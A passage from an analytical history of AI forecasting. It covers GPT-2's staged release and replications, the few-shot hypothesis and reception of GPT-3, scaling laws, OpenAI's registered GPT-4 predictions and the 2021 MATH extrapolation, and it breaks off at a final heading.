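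However, the samples were not enough for every kind of research. An adversary could retrain GPT-2 on different text, and when OpenAI's staff did this with Amazon reviews, the accuracy of an earlier detector fell to 76%. Outsiders needed the model itself to study this kind of evasion, but OpenAI named only four partner institutions. Rowan Zellers told Shevlane that his team built Grover after OpenAI offered them only limited access. The critics were therefore right that withholding the model prevented some useful research, but they did not show that releasing it would have helped defenders more than attackers.

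### The identification problem

Much of this dispute comes from what Shevlane calls the identification problem. To justify a staged release, a developer has to name an ability that is both risky and new. The developer has no reason to withhold the model if the ability is harmless, and withholding it achieves little if people can already get the ability elsewhere.

GPT-2 was an unusually good candidate for staged release because hardly anyone else could yet generate such coherent text, but the case for it was still hard to make. AI research usually advances in small steps over many papers, partly because a paper's first and last authors get most of the credit, which discourages large, long projects. As a result, no single paper looks like the point at which the technology became dangerous.

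The need for novelty also distorts the discussion of risk. For example, a government could use a language model to sort through its citizens' messages, but OpenAI could not have cited that risk to justify withholding GPT-2, because Google had already released BERT, which was about as good at that kind of task. OpenAI concentrated on fake text because GPT-2 was ahead of released models at generating it, whether or not fake text was the worst risk.

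Finally, a company that warns it has built something new and dangerous also sounds like it is claiming credit. University researchers already felt that company laboratories took too much credit for shared advances, so many of them heard OpenAI's warning as a boast. Anthropic faced similar suspicions in 2026 when it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview.

The critics' disbelief is therefore weaker evidence of OpenAI's foresight than it first appears, because some of them rejected OpenAI's claim to a breakthrough but said much less about whether larger models would keep improving.

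### The replications

In February Howard guessed that replicating GPT-2 would take another organisation at least a couple of months and cost about $100,000. A professor at New York University thought that one person with enough computing power could do it in a month or two.

The Grover team started in April and published in late May. It followed OpenAI's example and held back its largest models, but it released the training code. It also sent the models to researchers who asked by email, after Zellers looked up their names on Google.

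In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had rebuilt the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on it and used computing time worth about $43,000, which Google had given him. Clark called him to explain the possible misuses in more detail, but Leahy still leaned towards publishing. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian AI safety group, then told him that GPT-2 itself was fairly harmless, but that a habit of caution would matter for later, more powerful systems. That argument persuaded him at once. His model was also much weaker than he had believed. In *Addendum*, Leahy admitted to several beginner's mistakes, including letting his training and test data mix.

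Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, the Brown University students, did publish their model. They and their colleagues released *OpenGPT-2*, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 22 August, two days after OpenAI's third release. Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students with no experience of language modelling. They adapted Grover's code and estimated the cost of training at about $50,000, though Google again provided the computing time for free. Their model generally did slightly worse than the full GPT-2 and better than the 774-million-parameter version. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google wanted researchers to use its chips, which for a while were the easiest way to train such models. In September the software company Salesforce published a model slightly larger than GPT-2.

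Several companies cooperated with OpenAI. Hugging Face and AI21 Labs released no model larger than those OpenAI had released. The chipmaker Nvidia trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and published the code but not the model. Shevlane suggests that companies found cooperating easier than universities did because their managers can block a release and tend to worry about bad publicity.

Shevlane calls the result a partial success. He estimates that without the policy, a malicious actor could have downloaded something like the full GPT-2 about four to seven months earlier. Clark suspects that secrecy also encouraged replication, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. Leahy said that the mystery made the project more attractive, while the Grover and Brown teams wanted to study a model they could not get. This extra interest probably shortened the delay but could not have eliminated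 it, since an ordinary release would have given everyone the model in February. It may also have led to more models like GPT-2, and more public code for training them, than an ordinary release would have.

### Scoring the predictions

OpenAI was right about the quality of GPT-2's text. Zhang had written that none of the published samples was good enough for direct misuse, but he had compared them with the wrong set of unselected samples. After Alec Radford of OpenAI pointed out the error, Zhang added a correction saying that the unselected samples were much closer to the showcase stories than he had thought. The Cornell surveys later found that readers believed selected GPT-2 articles almost as often as real ones. OpenAI had already read thousands of samples, so its judgment of their quality was not a prediction. It did predict that more compute and data would bring further gains, and GPT-3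 confirmed this the following year.

OpenAI was mostly wrong about near-term misuse. Its February post listed possible abuses without dates, so strictly speaking it could not be proved false, but withholding the model would have made little sense if the danger were years away. OpenAI's staff monitored online forums and found some discussion of misuse, which had declined by mid-May, but no sign that anyone was writing the necessary code. By November Solaiman and colleagues had concluded that threats from less skilled actors were "not as immediate as we previously thought", though they could not rule out secret work by governments or sophisticated criminals. The Middlebury Institute, one of OpenAI's partners, showed that GPT-2 could produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies after further training, so misuse was possible even though monitoring found no clear case of it.

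The staged release does not explain why so little misuse appeared, because anyone could download the Brown students' model from late August and OpenAI still had no strong evidence of misuse in November. Clark accepts that the harms were further away than his team had thought and, at least up to 2024, less serious. He thinks the team ran too few experiments. It had tested fake news on readers, for example, but had no comparable evidence on impersonation. Because Clark was judging his own work, his admissions of error are more convincing than his claims of success.

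OpenAI made a modest and largely correct prediction about control. It expected that others could copy GPT-2, and hoped only to limit how many could do so at first and to gain time for discussion. It gained about half a year. But it probably overestimated how hard copying the model would be, since two students with free computing time were able to do it. In the longer run, control was impossible. Clark puts the cost of training GPT-2 at no more than $100,000 in 2019 and about $500 in 2024, and Willison (2024) reported that anyone could train the smallest version in 90 minutes for $20. Solaiman and colleagues had predicted in 2019 that using such models would come to require less skill and fewer resources.

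OpenAI's August 2019 forecast that the problems would grow with later models has held up best. Many specialists still regarded the episode as a joke at the time. OpenAI gave no measure or date, so it deserves credit only for predicting the direction. Five years later, Clark said that every use and misuse on the February list had happened, mostly with much better systems than GPT-2.

Later evidence supports the prediction about ability but is mixed about harm. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen reported that people who chatted with a human and with GPT-4.5 for five minutes judged the model to be the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a character. The marketing firm Graphite estimated the same year that about half of new English-language articles on the web were machine-written, though it relied on an imperfect detector. The *International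 AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that, in experiments, AI-generated content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing. It described the use of AI in scams and fraud as well documented, but found that its use for manipulation was not yet widespread. Fake text is therefore far more common and convincing than in 2019, but the political manipulation that OpenAI emphasised has grown less than the technology would allow.

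OpenAI's reasons were only partly right. Larger models did write more convincingly, but Clark says his team had imagined what "an evil OpenAI" would do, and few adversaries have OpenAI's skill and resources. In his view, abuse became common only when tools such as ChatGPT made the technology easy for anyone to use. He also thinks the most disruptive use up to 2024 was low-grade content published to make money, which was not on the February list. Solaiman and colleagues had come closer in November 2019. They expected someone to build a public text-generation service, warned that it could let unskilled people misuse the technology, and said the timing was hard to predict. OpenAI itself launched such a service in 2020, with GPT-3.

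## GPT-3 and the hypothesis about few-shot learning

When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it said it expected larger models to do better on tasks such as translation and question answering. GPT-3, with about 117 times as many parameters, was the first big test of that expectation. Its developers also tested the narrower idea that a larger model would be better at picking up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Brown, Mann and colleagues reported the results in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* on 28 May 2020.

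### The hypothesis

At the time, researchers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of labelled examples of that task. Brown and colleagues wanted to avoid this step because it requires a new dataset for every task, and because a large model trained on a narrow dataset can score well by exploiting accidental patterns in it. People, by contrast, can usually do a new language task after an instruction or a couple of examples.

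Brown and colleagues started from earlier work at OpenAI, which had found that loss fell smoothly as models grew. Lower loss tended to go with better scores on many tasks. To do a new task from examples in the prompt, a model has to draw on skills it absorbed into its parameters during training. The researchers therefore thought it "plausible" that few-shot learning would show similarly strong gains with scale.

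The last step was a guess. Little ordinary text looks like a list of solved problems followed by an unsolved one, so a model might get much better at predicting news stories and novels without getting better at learning from examples.

The early results were also poor. Without fine-tuning, GPT-2 correctly answered only 4% of the questions in Natural Questions, a benchmark of real Google searches. On CoQA, a benchmark of conversational questions about a passage, it scored 55 out of 100 on F1, which measures how closely an answer's wording matches a correct one. By 2020 the best fine-tuned system was more than 35 points ahead.

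Some researchers thought that scaling was reaching its limits. Earlier in 2020, Bisk and colleagues pointed out that doubling the size of the record-holding model had improved the score by only 1.5% on LAMBADA, a benchmark in which models predict the last word of a passage. They concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". Brown and colleagues quoted this in their paper and disagreed.

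### The test

OpenAI trained eight models, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on the same amount of text. The models shared most of GPT-2's design. The name GPT-3 usually refers to the largest, which had over 13 times as many parameters as the second largest.

The researchers tested each model on dozens of tasks in three settings. In one, the prompt contained only an instruction. In another, it also contained one worked example. In the few-shot setting, it contained as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100. The models' parameters stayed fixed in all three settings.

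Testing the hypothesis required comparing scores with and without examples in the prompt. Knowing more would raise larger models' scores even without examples, so the sign that they were also better at learning from the prompt would be a larger gain from the examples than small models got.

### GPT-3's scores

| Benchmark | No examples | One example | A few examples | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
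| CoQA (F1) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge (%) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Natural Questions (%) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| LAMBADA (%) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic (F1) | 23.6 | 34.3 | 36.5 | 89.1 |
| RACE-h, school English exams (%) | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |

GPT-3 closed most of GPT-2's gap on CoQA. On TriviaQA, it beat a fine-tuned system that could look up answers in 21 million documents, although GPT-3 could use only what it had learned in training.

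The benefit of examples often grew with model size, as the hypothesis implied. On Natural Questions, examples added about 1 point to the smallest model's score and 15 points to GPT-3's. These gains are weaker evidence than they look, because a model with a very low score gains few points even when its score doubles. Examples multiplied the smallest model's score by 2.7 and GPT-3's by 2. On TriviaQA, the benefit peaked at about 16 points in the 13-billion-parameter model and fell to 7 points in GPT-3.

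LAMBADA provides clearer support. A model that sees only the passage can't tell that it should finish the sentence with a single word, so it may continue in some other reasonable way. Brown and colleagues conveyed this rule by presenting the examples as fill-in-the-blank puzzles. Only the larger models benefited from this format, which raised GPT-3's score from 76.2% to 86.4% but lowered the smallest model's from 42.7% to 22.0%.

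Bisk and colleagues were wrong that scaling had stopped helping, but much of the improvement on LAMBADA came from a better way of asking the question. When given examples, OpenAI's 2.7-billion-parameter model scored 78.1%, well above the 68.0% of the 17-billion-parameter record holder.

GPT-3 remained weak at several kinds of task. It did no better than guessing when asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and it struggled to judge whether one sentence implied another. It had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in a fridge. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language tasks, it scored 71.8, slightly ahead of a fine-tuned version of Google's much smaller BERT at 69.0 but far behind the record of 89.0.

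People trying to tell GPT-3's short news articles from real ones were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, compared with 76% for the smallest model's articles. This supported OpenAI's 2019 forecast that machine-written text would become harder to detect as models grew.

Leaked test questions probably don't explain the main results. A bug had left some benchmark material in the training data, and retraining would have cost too much, so the researchers rescored the models on questions with no detected overlap. Most scores barely changed. The researchers flagged two benchmarks as doubtful and left out several that were almost entirely in the training data.

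### What the smaller models did not reveal

The jump in three-digit addition that Ganguli and colleagues later highlighted comes from these experiments. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8% of the sums right, and GPT-3 got 80%. OpenAI trained no models of intermediate size, so the results do not show how suddenly the ability appeared as the models grew.

GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, but only about a quarter of four-digit sums and a tenth of five-digit ones. To check whether it had memorised the answers, Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which suggests it was attempting the calculation.

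The smaller models' scores were also a poor guide to how GPT-3 would do on other tasks. All the smaller models scored close to chance on ANLI, a difficult test of whether one sentence follows from another. On its hardest round, GPT-3 closed almost half the gap between chance and the best system's score. But none of the eight models could reverse the letters of a word, and GPT-3 still failed at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. A score near zero might have meant that a task needed a larger model, a different prompt or a different method.

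Other models later showed similar jumps. According to Ganguli and colleagues, DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark where random guessing scores 25%. The 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%.

It was also unclear how the examples helped. When the researchers inserted stray punctuation between the letters of a word, GPT-3 recovered the word 8% of the time without examples, 45% with one and 67% with many. It had probably seen few such puzzles in training, so it seems to have learned the task from the prompt. Translation must depend on knowledge from training, and the examples may only show the model which skill to use. Brown and colleagues admitted they could not say where most tasks fell between these extremes.

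### How far the hypothesis was a forecast

Brown and colleagues published their hypothesis together with the results, so the paper can't establish what they expected beforehand. They may have formed the hypothesis before training GPT-3, or chosen it after seeing which results were most striking. There are three pieces of evidence that they had committed to it earlier.

The best evidence of an earlier forecast is the GPT-2 announcement, which OpenAI published 15 months before the GPT-3 paper. OpenAI forecast that scores would rise when the prompt contained no examples, but not that larger models would gain more from examples.

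The experiment's design is weaker evidence that OpenAI anticipated the result. OpenAI trained seven smaller models on the same amount of text, as a researcher measuring the effect of size would want, but small models take little compute to train and could have been added later.

The cost of the largest model also suggests that OpenAI expected a substantial gain, but it does not show that anyone was counting on few-shot learning. OpenAI could not afford to repeat the training run, which used a supercomputer that Microsoft had provided. The expected gain could have been lower loss, which OpenAI's scaling laws had already led it to predict, or better writing.

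The forecast could have been wrong, because the scores might have flattened, and Bisk and colleagues show that informed peers doubted the general direction. However, Brown and colleagues wrote only that strong gains were "plausible" and gave no number. OpenAI deserves credit for expecting scale to improve performance across many tasks, but the case that it predicted the improvement in few-shot learning is weaker.

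The paper's list of limitations contains forecasts that clearly came before their outcomes. Brown and colleagues expected that scaling text prediction alone would probably hit limits. They suggested learning the training objective from human judgements, fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and adding images. OpenAI later used human judgements and reinforcement learning to train ChatGPT, and GPT-4 could take images as input. However, these suggestions were partly plans, because OpenAI was choosing its own next projects. Another suggestion, a model of GPT-3's size that reads text in both directions, did not become the standard approach.

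### The reception in 2020

OpenAI published the paper without a blog post or a press campaign. Two years later, the essayist Gwern Branwen recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that many people had scoffed at the waste of training such a large model for moderate gains on benchmarks. As an early enthusiast, Gwern may have remembered the opposition as stronger than it was, but one of the sceptical posts survives.

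nostalgebraist (2020), a blogger who used GPT-2 heavily and admired it, called his post *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*. He wrote it within days of the paper's release. He thought GPT-2 had been a real advance because it showed what larger models of this type could do. By 2020 everyone knew that, so GPT-3 was just another, larger step. He compared the benchmark results to a child prodigy's perfect score on a school mathematics test, which is impressive but not a new theorem.

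His most specific objections concerned few-shot learning. On SuperGLUE, he saw an improvement from the first example and little from the rest. He also questioned the arithmetic tests, which gave the model 50 solved problems. He argued that a model that already knew how to add should not need the fiftieth, and that if it was working out the rules from the examples, it had a general reasoning ability that the authors would surely have emphasised. He was more interested in a test that they had treated as minor, in which GPT-3 read definitions of invented words and used them sensibly in sentences.

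Readers replied that nostalgebraist was underrating a confirmed prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the GPT-2 paper had predicted increasingly impressive and general abilities from scaling, and that GPT-3 had confirmed this. Another commenter asked nostalgebraist what he would have predicted for a model with 175 billion parameters. He answered that he would have expected better scores, with fine-tuned models still well ahead on most tasks. This fairly described the results, but he gave his answer after seeing them, and his critics had no numerical predictions either.

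The two sides also disagreed about what the graphs implied for larger models. nostalgebraist thought few-shot performance had levelled off on many tasks, including the one on word meanings. But according to a later comment, Matt Brockman closed half the gap on that task by rewriting the prompt, without fine-tuning. GPT-3 therefore had more ability than the published score suggested.

nostalgebraist made one clear forecast in the discussion. He expected that people who wanted a practical tool would always prefer fine-tuning, because a few days spent preparing a dataset would beat a cleverly written prompt. This was mostly wrong. Hundreds of millions of people now use language models simply by typing what they want, although developers first fine-tune the models to follow instructions. In a later review of his own post, he still endorsed most of its criticisms.

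Opinion shifted over the summer, when OpenAI gave selected users online access to the model. They could now try their own tasks, which the benchmarks had not covered. On 18 July, Willison (2020) called the resulting demonstrations "ridiculously cool" in *Tempering Expectations for GPT-3 and OpenAI's API*, but also recommended an article by Max Woolf that urged caution.

A reviewer for NeurIPS 2020, a leading AI conference, called the GPT-3 paper "a seminal paper". According to the conference's summary of the reviews, the work was novel for its strong results across diverse tasks with few or no examples, although GPT-3 was behind the best systems on most of them and few others could afford to reproduce it. The paper won a best-paper award that December. By then, according to Gwern, researchers were saying they had predicted it all along.

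On 14 October 2020, OpenAI and Stanford University convened researchers from fields including computer science, linguistics and philosophy. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarized the discussion the following February. Participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities had come merely from a larger model and more data. One said the growth in ability "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics", and several expected the trend to continue well beyond GPT-3.

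The report is better evidence of what researchers believed that autumn than of independent foresight. The participants had been able to see the demonstrations for months, two of the four authors had worked on the report while at OpenAI, and the meeting's rules kept the speakers anonymous. Tamkin and colleagues also left open whether causal reasoning and common sense would come with scale or need other techniques. One of the easier suggestions to check was that a developer might have only six to nine months before others could reproduce its results. Huawei announced a model of similar size in April 2021, about eleven months after the GPT-3 paper.

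### What outsiders inferred from the paper

Gwern was the best-documented outsider to see GPT-3's importance from the paper. The published results impressed Gwern, who was still impressed after a week with the model. The fullest argument is in Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay with some later additions.

Gwern had not predicted GPT-3 and admits in the essay to being surprised, because other large models had seemed to show that the gains were starting to shrink. Gwern had expected a model closer to 100 billion parameters and thought it might be hard to justify going further. The paper's graph of loss changed that view by showing that the earlier trend continued across another hundredfold increase in compute, with at most a slight departure from the predicted line.

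Gwern combined this with three other observations. GPT-3 could learn from examples although nobody had designed it to. Its design was old and simple, which left obvious room for improvement. Training it had cost roughly $5 million, by Gwern's estimate, which was expensive for a university laboratory but trivial for a government or a large company. A model 100 or 1,000 times larger was therefore affordable, and the graphs showed no sign that performance would stop improving with size.

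Like Amodei, Gwern argued that predicting text well requires a lot of other knowledge. The essay describes how a model might acquire it, with rough figures for the model's loss in bits per character. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits, and learning which letters are common reduces this to about 5. Learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4, and at 1 to 2 bits the model's sentences start to sound human. People manage about 0.7. The remaining errors are rare, so learning to match "he" and "she" to the right person reduces the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, though any reader would notice a mismatch.

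Before GPT-3, Gwern had found this argument logical but unconvincing, because learning these subtleties might have required more text than exists or models too large to build. GPT-3 was evidence that a model of affordable size could learn them.

Gwern's essay wrongly estimated that GPT-3 had roughly halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73. The first figure uses base-2 logarithms, but the formula behind the second uses natural logarithms. In natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss is about 2.3, so the loss fell by only about a quarter. The error does not weaken the essay's main argument, because the new abilities came with an even smaller fall in loss than Gwern estimated.

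Gwern acknowledged that the graphs had limits. When a questioner in the essay's imagined dialogue asked whether anyone had predicted quantitatively that these abilities would appear where they did, Gwern answered, "Not that I know of." Gwern also didn't claim to know what a larger model would learn. Other outsiders tried to estimate how larger models would score. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* extended GPT-3's benchmark trends to them, with the caveat that such projections become much less reliable the further they go.

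Outsiders who agreed that the GPT-3 paper was important disagreed about what would happen next. In July 2020, Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher in London, argued in *Are We in an AI Overhang?* that developers could already build far more powerful systems but had not realised it. He based this on GPT-3's obvious economic value and expected the model to trigger projects 100 times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook within months. Gwern thought that Google's laboratories had the money and chips but did not believe in scaling, and that few organisations would change course.

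Gwern was right at first. By late October 2020 nobody else had published a comparable model with more than 17 billion parameters, and nine months after Jones's post no publicly known project had come close to using 100 times GPT-3's compute. But by 2022 several organisations had built models the size of GPT-3, and Google's labs were prioritising scaling.

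## Numerical predictions made before training ended

Most of the advance statements about GPT-2 and GPT-3 predicted the direction of change but not its size. In 2022, while GPT-4 was still training, OpenAI recorded forecasts of how low the model's loss would go and how often it would solve short programming problems. It published the forecasts with the results in March 2023. The forecasts relied on a method that researchers at Baidu, MIT and OpenAI had been developing since 2017.

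### From learning curves to scaling laws

*Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) measured how fast a network's errors fall as the training set grows. The researchers worked at Baidu and included Greg Diamos, Amodei's former colleague. They studied translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In each field, they trained models on small subsets of a large dataset, roughly doubling the size each time, and searched for the model size that performed best on each subset. The experiments took about 50 years of processor time.

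In all four fields, errors followed a power law:

error = α × m^β

Here m is the number of training examples, and α is a constant that sets the height of the curve. The exponent β is negative and sets how fast errors fall. Under a power law, every doubling of the data cuts errors by the same percentage, so the curve becomes a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes.

Hestness and colleagues found exponents between −0.07 and −0.35, whereas most earlier theory had predicted −0.5 or −1. For German-to-English translation, the exponent was about −0.128, so doubling the data removed about 8.5% of the errors. Halving the errors would have taken about 225 times as much data, compared with four times as much at an exponent of −0.5.

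Better network designs lowered the whole line but did not make it steeper, so a forecaster could measure the slope in small experiments and expect it to hold in large ones. The line holds only over a middle range of data. A model trained on very few examples can only guess, and one trained on a great many eventually reaches a level of error that nothing can remove. A model of fixed size levels off sooner because it runs out of capacity, and the Baidu team described this by adding a constant to the formula.

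In 2019 Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues at MIT combined data and model size in one formula. Leaving aside a correction for models that do no better than guessing, it is:

error = A/D^α + B/N^β + E

D is the amount of data and N is the number of parameters. The first term is the error caused by too little data, the second is the error caused by too small a model, and E is the error that would remain if both were unlimited. Rosenfeld's team fitted the formula to small models trained on part of a dataset, then used it to predict the errors of larger models trained on more data. The formula also helps a developer choose between buying more data and training a larger model. If the first term is much larger than the second, doubling the model's size will reduce the error only slightly.

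Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published the best-known version in January 2020. Amodei was one of them. They measured loss on text and found three power laws, each of which holds when nothing else is in short supply:

| What grows | Formula for loss | Fall in loss from a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 16% |
| Data, in words or pieces of words (D) | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 20% |
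| Compute, in petaflop/s-days (C) | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | 11% |

A petaflop/s-day is the number of calculations a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ a second. The large constants only set the height of each line.

Training GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, for which the compute formula gives a loss of 1.76. The trend line in the GPT-3 paper, 2.57 × C^(−0.048), gives 1.73. The two figures are not strictly comparable because they were based on different text, but the trend had barely changed, and this continuity impressed Gwern. Anyone could have done the first calculation in January 2020 by guessing GPT-3's compute. OpenAI published no such forecast, so GPT-3 confirmed the formula but not a registered prediction.

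Kaplan and colleagues also pointed out that their formulas could not all hold forever. At around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times the compute used to train GPT-3, the compute formula would predict a lower loss than the data formula allowed. They expected the trend to break by that point.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI wrongly recommended putting most of any increase in compute into a larger model and relatively little into more data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow at about the same rate. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on about the same compute because it was trained on more than four times as much text. A scaling law describes how a particular training method performs at larger sizes, so a better method can exceed its predictions.

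### A forecast with invented numbers

The formula that OpenAI used for GPT-4 has three constants:

L(C) = aC^b + c

L is the loss and C is the compute. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which comes from the unpredictability of the text. The rest of the loss, aC^b, shrinks as compute grows, at a rate set by the negative exponent b.

Suppose a developer makes three small runs with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and measures losses of 3.00, 2.60 and 2.28 (invented numbers). The first tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.40 and the second by 0.32, which is 80% as much. Under the formula, each further tenfold increase will also lower the loss by 80% as much as the one before, so 10^b is 0.8 and b is about −0.097. Reductions that start at 0.40 and shrink by 20% each time add up to 2.00 in the long run, so a is 2.00 and c is 3.00 − 2.00 = 1.00.

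The developer now plans a run with a million units of compute, 10,000 times as much as the largest test. Over those four tenfold increases, the loss is predicted to fall by 0.26, 0.20, 0.16 and 0.13, which gives a forecast of 1.52.

If the developer had the right a and c but estimated b as −0.107, the forecast would be 1.46. In practice, an error in one constant changes the others too. The table shows what happens if the third run's loss is off by 0.01.

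| Loss measured in the third run | b | c | Forecast for the large run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.27 | −0.084 | 0.71 | 1.43 |
| 2.28 | −0.097 | 1.00 | 1.52 |
| 2.29 | −0.111 | 1.22 | 1.61 |

The forecast shifts by about nine times the measurement error. A miss of 0.09 is nearly as large as the improvement in loss from another tenfold increase in compute, which would be about 0.10 at that point. All three curves fit their small runs perfectly, so checking the fit would not reveal the error. Developers reduce the problem by making many small runs and keeping the recipe the same, but they can't rule out that something will behave differently at full size.

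### The GPT-4 predictions

OpenAI could not practically tune GPT-4 by trial and error at full size. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains that the company instead developed training methods that behaved predictably across a wide range of model sizes, and tested them by forecasting GPT-4's performance.

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training data. The researchers fitted L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is loss and C is training compute, to models trained in the same way with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. They made the forecast shortly after the run started and used none of its partial results. The curve predicted the final loss accurately. The GPT-4 Technical Report shows this in a graph that sets GPT-4's compute to 1, but does not give the constants.

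The other forecast concerned HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 problems that ask for a short function in the programming language Python. A program then tests whether the function works. If a model attempts the same problem many times, its pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed. OpenAI fitted this formula to models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute:

−(average of log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

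The logarithm makes slow progress visible. An improvement from one success in 1,000 attempts to one in 100 is as large on this scale as an improvement from one in 100 to one in 10. Ordinary benchmarks typically allow a single attempt, so the first improvement would hardly show on them.

Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered predictions of how well it would do on coding problems from the HumanEval benchmark, using only information from before training began. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and four of the others were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. OpenAI gives no reason for the miss, though it notes that performance on a single problem sometimes gets worse as models grow.

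The choice of problems made forecasting easier. The method requires a pass rate above zero for every small model, so OpenAI used only problems that each of these models solved at least once in a large number of attempts. OpenAI was therefore forecasting how fast a weak ability would improve. The method can't predict when a model will first solve a problem that no smaller model has solved.

The forecasts also can't be converted directly into a benchmark score. Suppose one model passes two problems 90% and 10% of the time, and another passes both 30% of the time. Their average log pass rates are identical, but the first model solves 50% of the problems on average and the second solves 30%. GPT-4 scored 67.0% on HumanEval, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5, but the report includes no advance forecast of GPT-4's score.

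OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 did well on a task where earlier models had done worse as they got larger. The task, called hindsight neglect, came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find such tasks. The model has to say whether a bet was a good idea given the odds, whatever the outcome. If someone risks $100 on a 5% chance of winning $10 and happens to win, the bet was still a bad one, but larger models had become more likely to judge such bets by their result. A forecaster who extended the trend from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would do worse than any of them.

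OpenAI did not publish advance forecasts for the results that impressed the public most. GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated US bar exam, while GPT-3.5 scored around the 10th. On GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the score rose from 57.1% to 92.0%, though GPT-4's training data included part of the benchmark's training set. Progress on other exams was uneven, and lower loss on code did not indicate which scores would change. GPT-4 got the same mark as GPT-3.5 in two advanced high-school English exams, and it scored 30 out of 150 on a mathematics contest for younger students, down from GPT-3.5's 36.

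The GPT-4 forecasts are much stronger evidence of foresight than a memo or a recollection, because they were numerical, OpenAI made them before it knew the result, and they could have proved wrong. However, outsiders have to trust OpenAI about the dates, because it released the forecasts and the outcomes together. It also chose which forecasts to release. Several large laboratories were using scaling laws to plan their models by 2022, so the loss forecast is evidence of a reliable method rather than of unusual insight.

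### Why loss is easier to predict than abilities

Ganguli and colleagues had compared loss to a seasonal average and a single task to one day's weather. Loss is easier to predict partly because it is measured on more data. A developer can measure it on millions of words, so random errors cancel out, but HumanEval has only 164 problems. A model with a true success rate of 67% will typically score 3 or 4 percentage points above or below that by chance, so even a perfect forecast of its ability would often miss by that much.

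Multiple-choice scores are also difficult to predict from loss, because loss depends only on the probability a model gives to the text that actually follows, while the scores also depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. The model gets a question right only if it gives the correct option a higher probability than every other option.

In an invented example, a small model gives the right answer a probability of 10% and the most tempting wrong answer 8%, with the rest going to other words, so it gets the question right. A larger model gives the right answer 20% and the tempting one 25%, so it gets the question wrong, although it has doubled the probability of the right answer and its loss has fallen. As models learn which answers sound plausible, they shift probability towards both the right answer and the tempting wrong one.

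To predict the final score, a forecaster needs to predict how probability will move among the wrong answers on each question, which scaling laws for loss don't cover. Each step from raw probability to final score weakens the link with compute, and the last step, which turns probabilities into right or wrong, discards the most detail. OpenAI kept some of this detail by using log pass rates, which may be one reason its coding forecasts worked.

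### The MATH extrapolation of 2021

A forecast about the MATH benchmark shows how badly a trend in scores can mislead. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published the benchmark, a set of 12,500 competition problems, in March 2021. They trained four sizes of GPT-2 on mathematics, and accuracy rose only from 5.4% to 6.9% as the models grew from about 0.1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3, given a few examples but no extra training, scored 5.2%. They calculated that if the trend continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%. They concluded that scaling alone was impractical and that the field would probably need new algorithms.

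The extrapolation's arithmetic was right. A line through the four scores rises by about 1.3 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size, so reaching 40% would take about 26 more tenfold increases. But in June 2022 Google's Minerva scored 50.3% with 540 billion parameters, about 10²³ times fewer than the extrapolation required.

The extrapolation had two serious weaknesses. It extended a trend measured over about one order of magnitude across another 26, starting near the bottom of the scale, where scores barely move and a straight line is weak evidence of later scores. It also assumed that only size would change, whereas Google trained Minerva further on scientific papers and web pages with mathematical content, had it write out its working, and took the most common answer from many attempts. Hendrycks and colleagues had stated this assumption clearly, and they were right that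 developers would not reach competent mathematics by scaling GPT-2's recipe alone. But readers who used the 10³⁵ figure to judge when models would become competent at mathematics got the date badly wrong, as did the forecasters in a contest on MATH that year.

### Later attempts to predict scores

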